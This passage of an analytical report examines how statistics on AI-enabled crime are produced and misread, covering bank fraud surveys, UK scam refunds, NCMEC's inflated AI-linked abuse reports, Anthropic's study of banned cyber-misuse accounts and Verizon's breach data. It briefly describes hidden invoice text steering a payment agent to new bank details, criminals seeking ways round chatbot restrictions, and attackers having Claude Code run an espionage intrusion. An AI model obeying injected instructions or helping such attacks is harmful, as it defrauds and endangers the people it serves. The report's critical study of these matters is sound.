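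The same respondents estimated that criminals used AI-generated techniques in about 19% of US fraud losses. If every other kind of fraud still cost firms $4.00 per dollar lost, AI-assisted fraud would have to cost almost $12 per dollar lost to account for the whole increase, and Randall reports no evidence that it does. The 19% is an informed guess. It is more than four times the share of losses reported to the FBI that came from complaints mentioning AI, which is plausible because victims often don't recognize AI. However, respondents attributed about a third of fraud losses to scams, and their firms have little evidence of how the criminals carried those out.

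BioCatch's 2026 survey of 1,440 financial leaders in 25 countries is larger but measures less. It asked for their views, and 81% said fraud attempts had increased. An executive would give the same answer whether attempts had risen by 1% or tripled. Among the 100 respondents in India, 93% believed AI had made criminals' methods more sophisticated, and 90% expected banks would find it extremely hard to tell AI-assisted activity from ordinary customer activity. If they are right, banks' own counts of AI fraud will become less reliable.

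According to the survey, about half of the Indian respondents' institutions lose more than $10 million a year to fraud of all kinds. But Gujarat Samachar gave these losses in rupees in a headline that begins *ભારતીય બેંકો પર AI સ્કેમનો મોટો ખતરો* ("Big threat of AI scams to Indian banks"), so readers could easily take them for losses to AI scams.

In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte, which advises banks on fraud, forecast that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the total losses reported to the FBI that year for online crime of every kind, so the $40 billion is a projection of all such losses, not just those involving AI. Reported losses had reached almost $21 billion by 2025 and were growing nearly as fast as Deloitte expected, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only 4.3% of that amount. Even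 if losses reach $40 billion by 2027, it won't be possible to work out from that total how much AI contributed.

Suppliers have an interest in an alarming number, and so do some of the people who answer their surveys. A head of fraud prevention who tells colleagues that criminals now use AI has a good argument for a larger budget. In the LexisNexis survey, four in five respondents rated AI capabilities as very or extremely important when choosing a supplier, and 62% of institutions planned to invest in AI-enhanced identity checks. The 19% figure could still be right, and fraud teams may well be the best-informed people available, but a survey of their opinions is weak evidence about methods they seldom observe.

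### Who pays for the loss

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised scams. The rules cover consumers, charities and very small businesses that send money to another UK account through the main domestic transfer systems. The limit is £85,000, and victims have 13 months to claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses the rules covered, according to UK Finance.

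Refunds give customers a strong reason to report scams to their bank, so they should raise the reporting rate. Victims of purchase scams recovered 62% of their losses in 2024 and 78% in 2025. Some of the recent growth in cases may therefore come from people who would not previously have reported losing £100 on concert tickets that never arrived. Refunds also give banks a reason to prevent scams. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) summarises an independent review for the payments regulator, which found that the UK's policies on authorised scams had reduced losses in their first year. The reduction is presumably relative to what losses would have been without the policies, because recorded losses on the main transfer system rose by 20% in 2025.

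The rules give banks almost no reason to find out whether AI was involved. Purchase scams make up 71% of authorised cases, and the average loss is £671. Even if an investigator spent a day working out whether the seller's photographs or messages came from an AI model, the bank would usually owe the same refund.

UK Finance has a reason to record where scams begin. It complains of an "asymmetry of liability", because banks have to reimburse victims while the platforms and phone networks that criminals use do not. It wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute financially, and figures on the share of scams that start online support that case. The review of the refund rules, which Seers (2026) reports for Reuters, makes these figures more valuable. A count of scams that use AI would help the banks' argument less, because it would not show which company should pay.

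The consumer group Which? (2026) also wants technology companies to do more. It sees the sharp rise in scams using international transfers and transfers within the same bank, neither of which the refund rules cover, as a sign of increasingly sophisticated "AI-driven scams". Losses on international transfers rose by 40% in 2025. But banks have more to lose on payments they must refund, so they may watch those more closely. That would push criminals towards the other kinds of payment whether or not they used AI.

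American banks face different incentives. In the LexisNexis survey, US firms said they reimbursed only 31.2% of scam losses, so their customers have less to gain by reporting a scam. Banks can also use AI as an excuse, because losing money to an undetectable deepfake sounds better than missing an obvious warning sign. But admitting that a deepfake got through identity checks could embarrass the bank and its supplier. A bank could therefore have reason to emphasise AI when describing the general threat and to say little about its own cases.

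### Whether the bank needs to know

Banks can reasonably argue that AI makes little difference to their job. Staff stop a suspicious payment because of the amount, the payee or the customer's behaviour, and the test for a refund is whether a fraudster deceived the customer, whatever tools he used. This view fits feedback from account providers in a report by Open Banking (2026), the body behind the UK system that lets other firms start payments from customers' bank accounts. The providers described fraud as becoming more sophisticated "rather than changing fundamentally", and said it was growing roughly in line with the number of payments. Open Banking calls this feedback anecdotal.

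The reply is convincing for a single payment but less so for a bank's choice of defences. A bank that identifies customers by their voices needs to know how often clones fool the system. Banks also warn customers about common tricks, and advice to listen for a familiar voice could do harm if criminals can copy one. AI could also affect some refunds, because a bank may refuse to pay a customer who was grossly negligent. Someone who obeyed a perfect imitation of her daughter's voice has a stronger case than someone who ignored several warnings from the bank, but she can make it only if she knows the voice was fake.

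The argument is weakest when the AI belongs to the victim. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes a small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent uses them. The business might claim a refund for an unauthorised payment, but the bank can answer that the owner gave the agent permission to pay invoices. The business might instead claim under the rules for authorised scams, but those apply when a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and in this case the fraudster manipulated software. The bank would have to establish what the agent did before deciding whether to refund the business.

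RUSI also describes a real case in which the shopper made the payment. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters set up copies, and a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers to shopping questions. If a customer followed such a recommendation and paid by bank transfer for shoes that never came, she would have suffered an AI-enabled harm even if the fraudsters had used no AI themselves, but her bank would record it as a purchase scam.

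## Child-abuse reports and the million that came from one company

Banks have little reason to record whether a fraud involved AI, but online platforms in the United States must by law report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they find, and the reporting form has a box for generative AI. The national tipline received 1.5 million reports with an AI connection for 2025, about 67 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI. Almost three-quarters of the tipline reports came from one part of Amazon, and Amazon says none of those concerned an AI-generated image.

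### The CyberTipline and the duty to report

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established, has run the CyberTipline since 1998. The tipline takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public and makes them available to police in the United States and abroad. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports for 2025. Companies sent more than 99% of them, and five companies sent over three-quarters.

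A report is a notification that may contain many files or none, and the same file can appear in many reports. Images of one child have reached NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Even without AI, the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of children or offenders.

A federal statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers*, requires a company to report an apparent offence "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has actual knowledge of it. The company doesn't have to search for offences, and it has "sole discretion" over what it puts in the report. It can therefore lawfully send no reports because it never scans its service, or scan a great deal and send a million reports that contain almost no information.

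Changing what platforms must report can by itself greatly change the totals. In 2024 Congress extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement. Platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the new law and says the higher number reflects the crime more realistically.

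### What the 1.5 million contains

NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 for that year, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. In July 2025, NCMEC gave The New York Times a figure of 485,000 for the first half of the year, according to The Star's reprint of the article, *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). Two months later, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gave a lower figure for the same six months, 440,419, without explaining the difference. The Times had attributed 380,000 cases to Amazon and 75,000 to OpenAI. Those add up to 455,000, which is more than 440,419, so these figures can't all be counts of the same thing.

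NCMEC published a breakdown of the full-year total in March 2026. It separated out Amazon's reports, sorted about half of the rest into five categories, and listed another group in which AI's role was unclear. Most of its figures are minimums, such as "more than 7,000", so the shares below are approximate.

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' scans of training data | 1,100,000 | 73% |
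| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 | 0.5% |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and typing a prompt | 30,000 | 2% |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 | 10% |
| Other uses of AI, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 | 0.2% |
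| AI connection, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 | 9% |
| In no published category | about 70,000 | 5% |

The five categories add up to 197,000, or about half of the 400,000 reports that came from elsewhere. Another third have an AI connection that NCMEC couldn't identify. That leaves about 70,000 reports unexplained, though some of the gap may come from rounding in the 1.5 million figure.

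Only the 7,000 or so reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated material clearly match what most people would take the total to mean. NCMEC's annual report gives a broader figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material, which is the sum of three rows of the table. Four-fifths of these are the 145,000 reports without a text prompt. NCMEC describes them in one place as using AI to "engage or alter" a file and in another as using it to "alter or manipulate" one. If a user uploads an abuse image to a chatbot and types nothing, the first description might fit but the second would not. The upload is serious in either case, but it doesn't show what the user wanted the chatbot to make, or whether it made anything.

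### From one checkbox to a headline

*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, is about the form's "Generative AI" checkbox. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, a ticked box means that a file contains content "believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had interviewed NCMEC and several companies for an earlier study, and found that companies also ticked the box for many other reasons. A company might tick it for a new AI-generated image, a typed request for one, an attempt to upload a known image as part of a prompt, or an old photograph in a set of training data.

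Amazon's reports belonged to the last group. The company collects pictures and videos from the public web to train its models, and removes anything that resembles known abuse material before training. Its software converts each file into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. A loose matching threshold catches altered copies of a known image but also matches unrelated pictures. Amazon deliberately used a loose threshold and reported the matches through an account it had created for its AI projects.

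The checkbox made these reports look the same as reports of new AI-generated images. NCMEC then added them together and released the total. The Times described the 485,000 as reports of AI-generated material, "including stills and videos", and other outlets repeated this description, including Engadget in *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* (2025). In a September article, NCMEC described the contents of the reports more carefully but gave no breakdown. It quoted a senior official who said that the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm", which was not true of most of the AI-related reports.

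The figures looked suspicious at the time. About 35 companies were reporting AI-generated material, but Amazon accounted for 78% of the half-year total. Stability AI, which makes a popular image generator, had reported fewer than 30 cases. NCMEC told the Times that the companies with the most reports typically look hardest. That is a good general rule, but it didn't explain what Amazon had found.

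It took three corrections to establish what the reports were. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* (2026), the Times made the first a day after publication, clarifying that the 485,000 reports included attempts to create material as well as finished material. This description was still wrong for Amazon's share of the reports.

The second came on 29 January 2026, when Bloomberg published an investigation. The full text is available in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and that its software had matched files against a database of images of real victims. Pfefferkorn, whose letter appeared the same day, concluded that all 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 were of known abuse images. But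 Amazon had also told Bloomberg that its threshold produced "a high percentage of false positives", and the next day Pfefferkorn added a note that many of the reports might not involve abuse material.

The third correction came in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Amazon (2026) wrote that it had reported 1,098,047 possible matches in 2025, and that human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376. The other 1,093,671, or 99.6%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted them. Over nine months, the public account of what had been reported had changed from AI-generated abuse images to photographs of real abuse, and then to almost entirely false positives.

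Even people who knew of the investigation continued to use the old figure. In a March 2026 letter to NCMEC, Grassley (2026), the Republican senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, cited the 440,419 reports as an example of "skyrocketing" AI-related cases, and in a later question cited Bloomberg's article on Amazon's training data. By November, some users of the data had dropped Amazon's reports. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives the smaller total and warns that many of the reports don't establish AI's role.

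### Amazon's defence and NCMEC's reply

Amazon told Bloomberg that it had set an over-inclusive threshold to avoid missing anything. That makes sense for filtering training data. Amazon says it scanned billions of items, so a developer would hardly notice the loss of a million harmless ones, whereas leaving in a single abuse image would be a serious failure. If Amazon scanned two billion items, for instance, only about one in 1,800 triggered a false alarm, but genuine matches were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them 250 to one.

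The defence is much weaker as a reason for reporting every match. Amazon could have used a loose threshold to decide what to delete and a stricter test to decide what to report. It already had such a test in its photo-storage service, where human reviewers check matches.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash, and it told the Senate committee that investigators could not act on any of the 1.1 million, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Amazon said in January that it lacked the necessary data because of how it had obtained the files. By April, however, it had found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed images and passed them to NCMEC.

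Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations. Amazon could have explained in a few sentences what it was scanning and why false matches were likely. NCMEC controlled the form and had known since at least early 2025 that companies used the checkbox in different ways. She asked NCMEC to replace the checkbox with options that specify how AI was involved.

NCMEC replied within a day that it was in the early stages of a multi-year overhaul of the reporting system, which would allow "more granular and clearer reporting". It added that companies decide what to enter, so a better form would help only if they filled it in. Amazon, for instance, could have given its explanation in the existing form's free-text field. More specific checkboxes would still help, because it is easier to program software to tick the right one than to rely on someone reading a million comments.

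The changes made public by August 2026 were to the companies' own procedures. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists them for eight companies. Amazon now has people confirm a match from the public web before reporting it, and includes the file and its source address in the report. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, adds the user's image prompt to its reports when there is one. The list includes no new AI options on NCMEC's form.

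### Why a company would report too much

A large platform that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. Before Congress raised the fines in 2024, the maximums were $150,000 and $300,000. The statute sets no penalty for a report that is mistaken or empty. A company that is unsure about a match therefore has a legal reason to report it, and doing so is cheaper than having a person check it first.

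The fines alone probably don't explain Amazon's behaviour, because they are small for a company of its size and apply only when it knows about the material. Amazon would worry more about its reputation, since the public would not easily forgive a company that had found abuse images and said nothing. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had predicted over-reporting because of both the fines and the risk to reputation before the Times article appeared, according to Techdirt.

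High numbers can also make a company look diligent. NCMEC complained to the Senate committee that many companies "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions lack basic information. Other platforms also over-reported, in ways that had nothing to do with AI. TikTok routinely sent content unrelated to child exploitation, and Discord sent adult and gory material. NCMEC and the police have to sort through all of this, while the companies bear little of the burden. Newer AI laws that require incident reports could lead to the same over-reporting.

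NCMEC receives public money and industry donations, so evidence of a fast-growing threat helps it argue for more resources. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, which might have made NCMEC slower to criticise the company in public. These interests did not necessarily affect the 2025 figures, and by January 2026 the head of NCMEC's tipline was telling Bloomberg that nothing could be done with Amazon's reports.

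### The Internet Watch Foundation's count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material online and works to have it removed, has its own analysts assess the images and videos it counts. Its totals are far smaller than NCMEC's. The figures below come from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, except the 2026 figure, which comes from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The image counts for 2024 and 2025 were calculated by subtraction.

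| Realistic AI-generated abuse material | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | not given |
| Images | 6,994 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | not given |

The IWF announced in October 2026 that it had found 40% more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. It now counts 4,512 images for 2025, slightly fewer than the table shows. Since this compares half a year with a full one, the rate rose by much more than 40%. But 2025 was also a low year, with about a third fewer images than 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600 images, 80% more than in 2024.

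The fall in images in 2025 coincided with a very large rise in videos. IWF analysts think some offenders switched from images to videos as freely downloadable video models improved. The IWF also cautions that its video total depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. A few large finds can also shift the numbers. The average AI-related report led to 36 images and videos in 2024 but only 16 in 2025, so the number of files rose by only about 14% even though reports rose by 154%.

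AI-generated material is still a small part of what the IWF finds. The organisation responded to more than 300,000 reports that included abuse material in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026), so the 491 with realistic AI-generated imagery were fewer than one in 600. The true share may be higher, because analysts may class some AI-generated images as photographs. They used to recognise many of these images by an overly polished look, but this was no longer a reliable sign by 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

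The IWF is not neutral either. It campaigns for laws that would make companies test their models before release, and IWF (2026) presented the latest figures alongside a call for the European Union to act. But someone has looked at the files behind its totals, and it publishes enough detail to show that the number of images fell in a year when it reported record levels of AI material.

### The real problem behind the inflated total

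Amazon's false positives are not evidence that AI-generated abuse material is rare. The company compared files with a list of known images, which newly generated images would not normally match, so its scan could have missed thousands of them. The million reports should be removed from the total, but removing them should not change anyone's estimate of how much AI-generated material exists.

Pfefferkorn went further and called it "really good news" that reports of such material were "very low-volume". She relied on the tipline head's statement to Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Two months later, NCMEC's breakdown showed about 400,000 reports from other sources, which doesn't fit that description. Amazon AI Services had filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those were marked as AI-related, the number from everyone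 else rose from about 36,000 in 2024 to 400,000 in 2025, an elevenfold increase. Much of that increase could come from more scanning and more use of the checkbox, but it doesn't support the idea that the problem is small.

Companies also fail to label much AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000, about 14 times as many. The reporting system therefore produced far too many AI-related reports even though companies labelled far too few AI-generated files. NCMEC's staff can label only what they receive, and AI companies can't report people who run models at home.

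Children who discover fake images of themselves can provide evidence that doesn't depend on AI companies. In Britain they can use Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. It received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (CADE Project, *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 2026). Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. By the end of June, analysts had confirmed 268 reports of suspected fakes as illegal material (ESCB, 2026). A child usually knows whether a photograph is real, so these reports are less likely to be mistaken than a scammed investor's guess about whether a chatbot was involved. But many children will be too ashamed to make a report.

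NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims whom offenders depicted in AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025. This count is the closest thing to a minimum for the number of children harmed. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

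## Cyberattacks as seen by an AI company, breach investigators and researchers of criminal forums

When a criminal uses a chatbot to prepare a cyberattack, the chatbot's provider may have a record of the conversation, and investigators may later find traces of the break-in on the victim's computers. The provider and the investigators rarely have each other's evidence. Academics who study criminal forums usually have neither, but they can read what hackers and fraudsters tell each other about AI. Large studies based on each of these three sources came out in 2026. All of them found that many criminals use AI, mostly for routine work, but none counted the attacks in which criminals used it. The widely repeated claims that criminals used AI in 31% of data breaches and 80% of ransomware attacks are wrong.

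### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Anthropic banned other accounts for the same reason, but chose these because it knew enough about them to classify what their users had done. The sample is therefore more likely to include someone who spent weeks building malicious software than someone who asked one suspicious question and left.

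Anthropic closed about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025 alone, so the 832 are a tiny and unusual group and can't show how common cyber misuse is. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a sample chosen for its detail can't show that either.

The team summarised each user's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, the nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 matches, and the typical account matched 16 different techniques. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on most of the same accounts, the matches include users who had Claude write code for a technique as well as users who had Claude carry it out. A request for a program that copies files from a hacked computer therefore counts as data collection, even if nobody runs the program.

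| What the user sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware and other attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Gaining greater control of a system, or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation. Only 54 users sought help moving from one computer to another inside a network, accounting for 0.7% of all matches.

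Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the threat the user posed, including intent and skill, up to 35 for how much Claude could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these factors, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. A user who builds working malware but has no known victim could therefore score as much as 70, when multiplying would give zero. Adding suits a score meant for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but an account can get a high score without having harmed anyone, and Guru and colleagues note that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

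The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Almost all of this increase must have been a shift from low to medium. Verizon had data on 793 of the accounts, up to February 2026, and fewer than 1% of them (seven at most) were rated high or critical.

### Why the risk ratings rose

Guru and colleagues mainly credit a change in what attackers asked for. Between the two half-years, matches for finding user accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and those for automated data theft by 6.2%, while those for developing attack tools fell by 12%. They infer from the growth in the first two that the attacker is already inside the network. But that doesn't follow if the matches include code written in advance, because a malicious program can contain a function for listing accounts before anyone uses it. The shifts are also modest. The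 typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, and the emphasis on the early stages of an attack did not change much.

Modest shifts in scores can still produce a large jump in the ratings. If the medium category starts at 45 points and a quarter of accounts go from 44 to 46, the share rated medium or higher rises by 25 percentage points, although the average score rises by only half a point.

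Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and their scoring method makes this quite likely. Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful requests, help determine the impact part of the score, and Verizon lists the number of detections among the signals behind the ratings. A classifier that catches more could raise a user's score even if the user's behaviour stayed the same. Better monitoring would also produce fuller records, which could bring different kinds of accounts into the sample. Anthropic could check how much the classifiers matter by running its current ones on the older accounts and rescoring those accounts.

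The score also includes Claude's capacity to enable the harm, so a more capable model could raise the ratings even if attackers made the same requests. They would be getting more help, but that wouldn't mean they had become more ambitious.

Another possibility is that Anthropic can't see most of what happens after the preparation. If 100 criminals write malware with Claude and 60 later break into a network and move through it, but only six ask Claude for help at that point, Anthropic's records would show 6% of users reaching this stage instead of the true 60%. The other 54 might be using ordinary hacking tools, or a model that runs on their own computers. Bans also hide later stages, because a user whose account Anthropic closes during the preparation has to continue somewhere else.

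Hidden activity could easily explain why the 6.5% is so low. It could explain the rise in the ratings only if more late-stage work had become visible to Anthropic, which may have happened. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers had Claude Code, the company's programming agent, carry out much of the operation inside victims' networks. The campaign got the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. If the attackers had asked Claude for scripts and run them by hand, Anthropic would have seen much less of the attack, even if the harm to the victims had been the same. About 80% of the accounts in the study misused Claude Code, so some of the late-stage activity in the second half-year could be work that attackers used to do themselves, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

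Attackers probably handed more of their work to Claude over the year, as many legitimate programmers did. But the rise from 33% to 56% is a poor measure of the increase, because it reflects both the attackers' behaviour and the company's ability to notice it.

### What Verizon's breach investigators recorded

The American telecoms company Verizon compiles its annual breach report from the records of almost a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, police forces and insurance brokers. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, in which somebody obtained data without permission. The report covers only organisations as victims, so it leaves out scams against individuals such as the retired teacher.

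Verizon's framework describes each breach by who was responsible, what they did, what they targeted and how it affected the victim. It has seven categories for what they did, such as hacking, malware and error, and none for AI. The main findings about AI in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) include no figure for the share of breaches in which attackers used it. Such a figure would be hard to produce, because a malicious program can leave the same traces whether a person or a model wrote it. Verizon's analysts themselves ask whether the organisation under attack could even see that attackers were using AI.

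Verizon took its evidence on how attackers use AI from Anthropic's 793 accounts, so its conclusions are not an independent check on Anthropic's. The two companies still emphasise very different things. Guru and colleagues warn that attackers are drifting towards the riskiest activities, while Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

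To test whether AI was helping attackers use unusual methods, Verizon's analysts counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique that attackers had asked Claude about. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. This is good evidence that most requests were for familiar techniques, but much weaker evidence that attackers did nothing new, because the analysts could only look up techniques already in MITRE's catalogue. According to Guru and colleagues, the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that chains the stages of an attack together and decides what to do next, which was the most unusual feature of the espionage campaign.

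Verizon warns that its assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published". The report appeared in May 2026, but the breaches it covers end in October 2025 and the data on accounts ends in February 2026. In a late addition, the analysts note that by April AI models had become good enough at finding software flaws to alarm leading experts. The finding that AI mainly speeds up known methods describes 2025 and may no longer hold.

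Verizon also compared how attackers used Claude with how breaches began. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques attackers asked Claude about for getting into a network, but it started 16% of breaches. That share was the same as the year before, although an analysis for the previous year's report had found that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing of organisations more successful, but says it can't tell whether the same is true of fraud against individuals.

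That is a reasonable reading, but phishing's share could have stayed stable even if AI had a large effect. If AI had doubled both the number of breaches that began with phishing and the number that began in other ways, phishing would still account for 16%. The total number of breaches in the report can't show whether this happened. Verizon has added contributors and now collects far more data on extortion campaigns and ransomware groups, so its count would have grown even if crime had not.

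### How 31% became an AI figure

The main finding of the 2026 report was that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time as the way attackers first got in. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes these breaches as starting with "vulnerability exploitation in an AI world", and two sentences later it mentions attackers using AI to exploit known flaws faster.

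The 31% is the share of breaches that Verizon's investigators found had begun with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker had ever used AI. Some readers took it as a measure of AI use. Thailand's national cybersecurity response team did so in ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), whose headline continues "in 31% of Recent Data Breaches". So did the security news site Hackread in *Verizon DBIR*, whose headline continues "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches". Misread this way, the comparison with stolen passwords becomes a claim that AI-related breaches have overtaken those that began with stolen passwords.

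The rise has other plausible causes. The typical organisation had 16 critical flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43. Many of the flaws were old, and only 20% of those that attackers exploited almost every day had entered the public register in 2024 or 2025. Stolen credentials fell from 22% of breaches to 13%, partly because Verizon began separately counting pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to talk the victim into helping. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%.

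AI may well have helped with some of the breaches that began with a software flaw. Exploiting flaws made up 32% of the techniques for getting into a network that attackers asked Claude about. The 32% is a share of requests to a chatbot and the 31% is a share of breaches, so their closeness is a coincidence.

Verizon's press release is more dramatic than the report it publicizes. The release, which journalists on deadline are more likely to read, says that AI is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry", whereas the analysts' advice in the report is "Refinement, not revolution".

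### The claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and Verizon found it in 48% of breaches. Researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safety Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk, completed a working paper on it in April 2025. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed about 80% of those in 2024 to attackers who used AI.

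This definition classifies attackers rather than individual attacks. If a gang used a chatbot once to correct the English in a ransom note, and then carried out 100 attacks with its usual tools, all 100 would count. A few large gangs carry out many of the attacks, so classifying only a handful of them as AI users could produce a very high percentage.

The evidence about the gangs was also weak. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected in late 2025 that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without showing that they did. He pointed out that it included Emotet, a malicious program that had been inactive for years. MIT Sloan then replaced the paper with a notice that the authors were revising it in response to reviews. Michael Siegel, a co-author, replied that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that somebody should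 find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points may be right, but they don't support the 80% figure.

### What criminals tell each other

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that contained terms related to AI and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. The search terms included words as common as "model" and "prompt", so this total is a poor measure of how many criminals use AI. The paper's evidence comes from the discussions the researchers read. Two of them analysed about 3,200 threads, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

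The title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents let one person do what used to take a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots help criminals with programming and chores but change the business little. Hughes and colleagues found signs of both, but little disruption. Chatbots saved experienced programmers time on ordinary coding but gave little help to beginners, who were better served by the ready-made attack scripts that circulate cheaply on the forums. Chatbots advertised as built for crime attracted a lot of excitement, but very few people reported success with them.

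AI made more difference in schemes that already depended on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. But some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims because lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead.

The researchers also found that AI companies' safety measures did some good. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around the restrictions were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. This finding is more believable because Hughes and colleagues are critical of the AI industry, and they admit that it may seem surprising in a paper like theirs.

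They later extended the data to July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read another sample of 575. From January 2026, forum users widely adopted Claude for programming. They still used it mostly for general coding, and beginners still complained that it produced little of use to them. Some users announced that they had finished a software project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. The breaches in Verizon's data all happened before this adoption.

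Hughes and colleagues also had a language model sort the original 97,895 threads. It labelled 106 as describing how AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. The researchers read the threads it had picked out and found that about 80% did concern AI and coding, but the specific labels were almost always wrong. If they had published the figure of 106 without checking, it would have looked like a small but precise count of criminals whom AI had helped.

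In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied fraud on Dread, a large dark-web forum that works much like Reddit. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026, and assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud. They then searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including the names of popular chatbots and words such as "deepfake".

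| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
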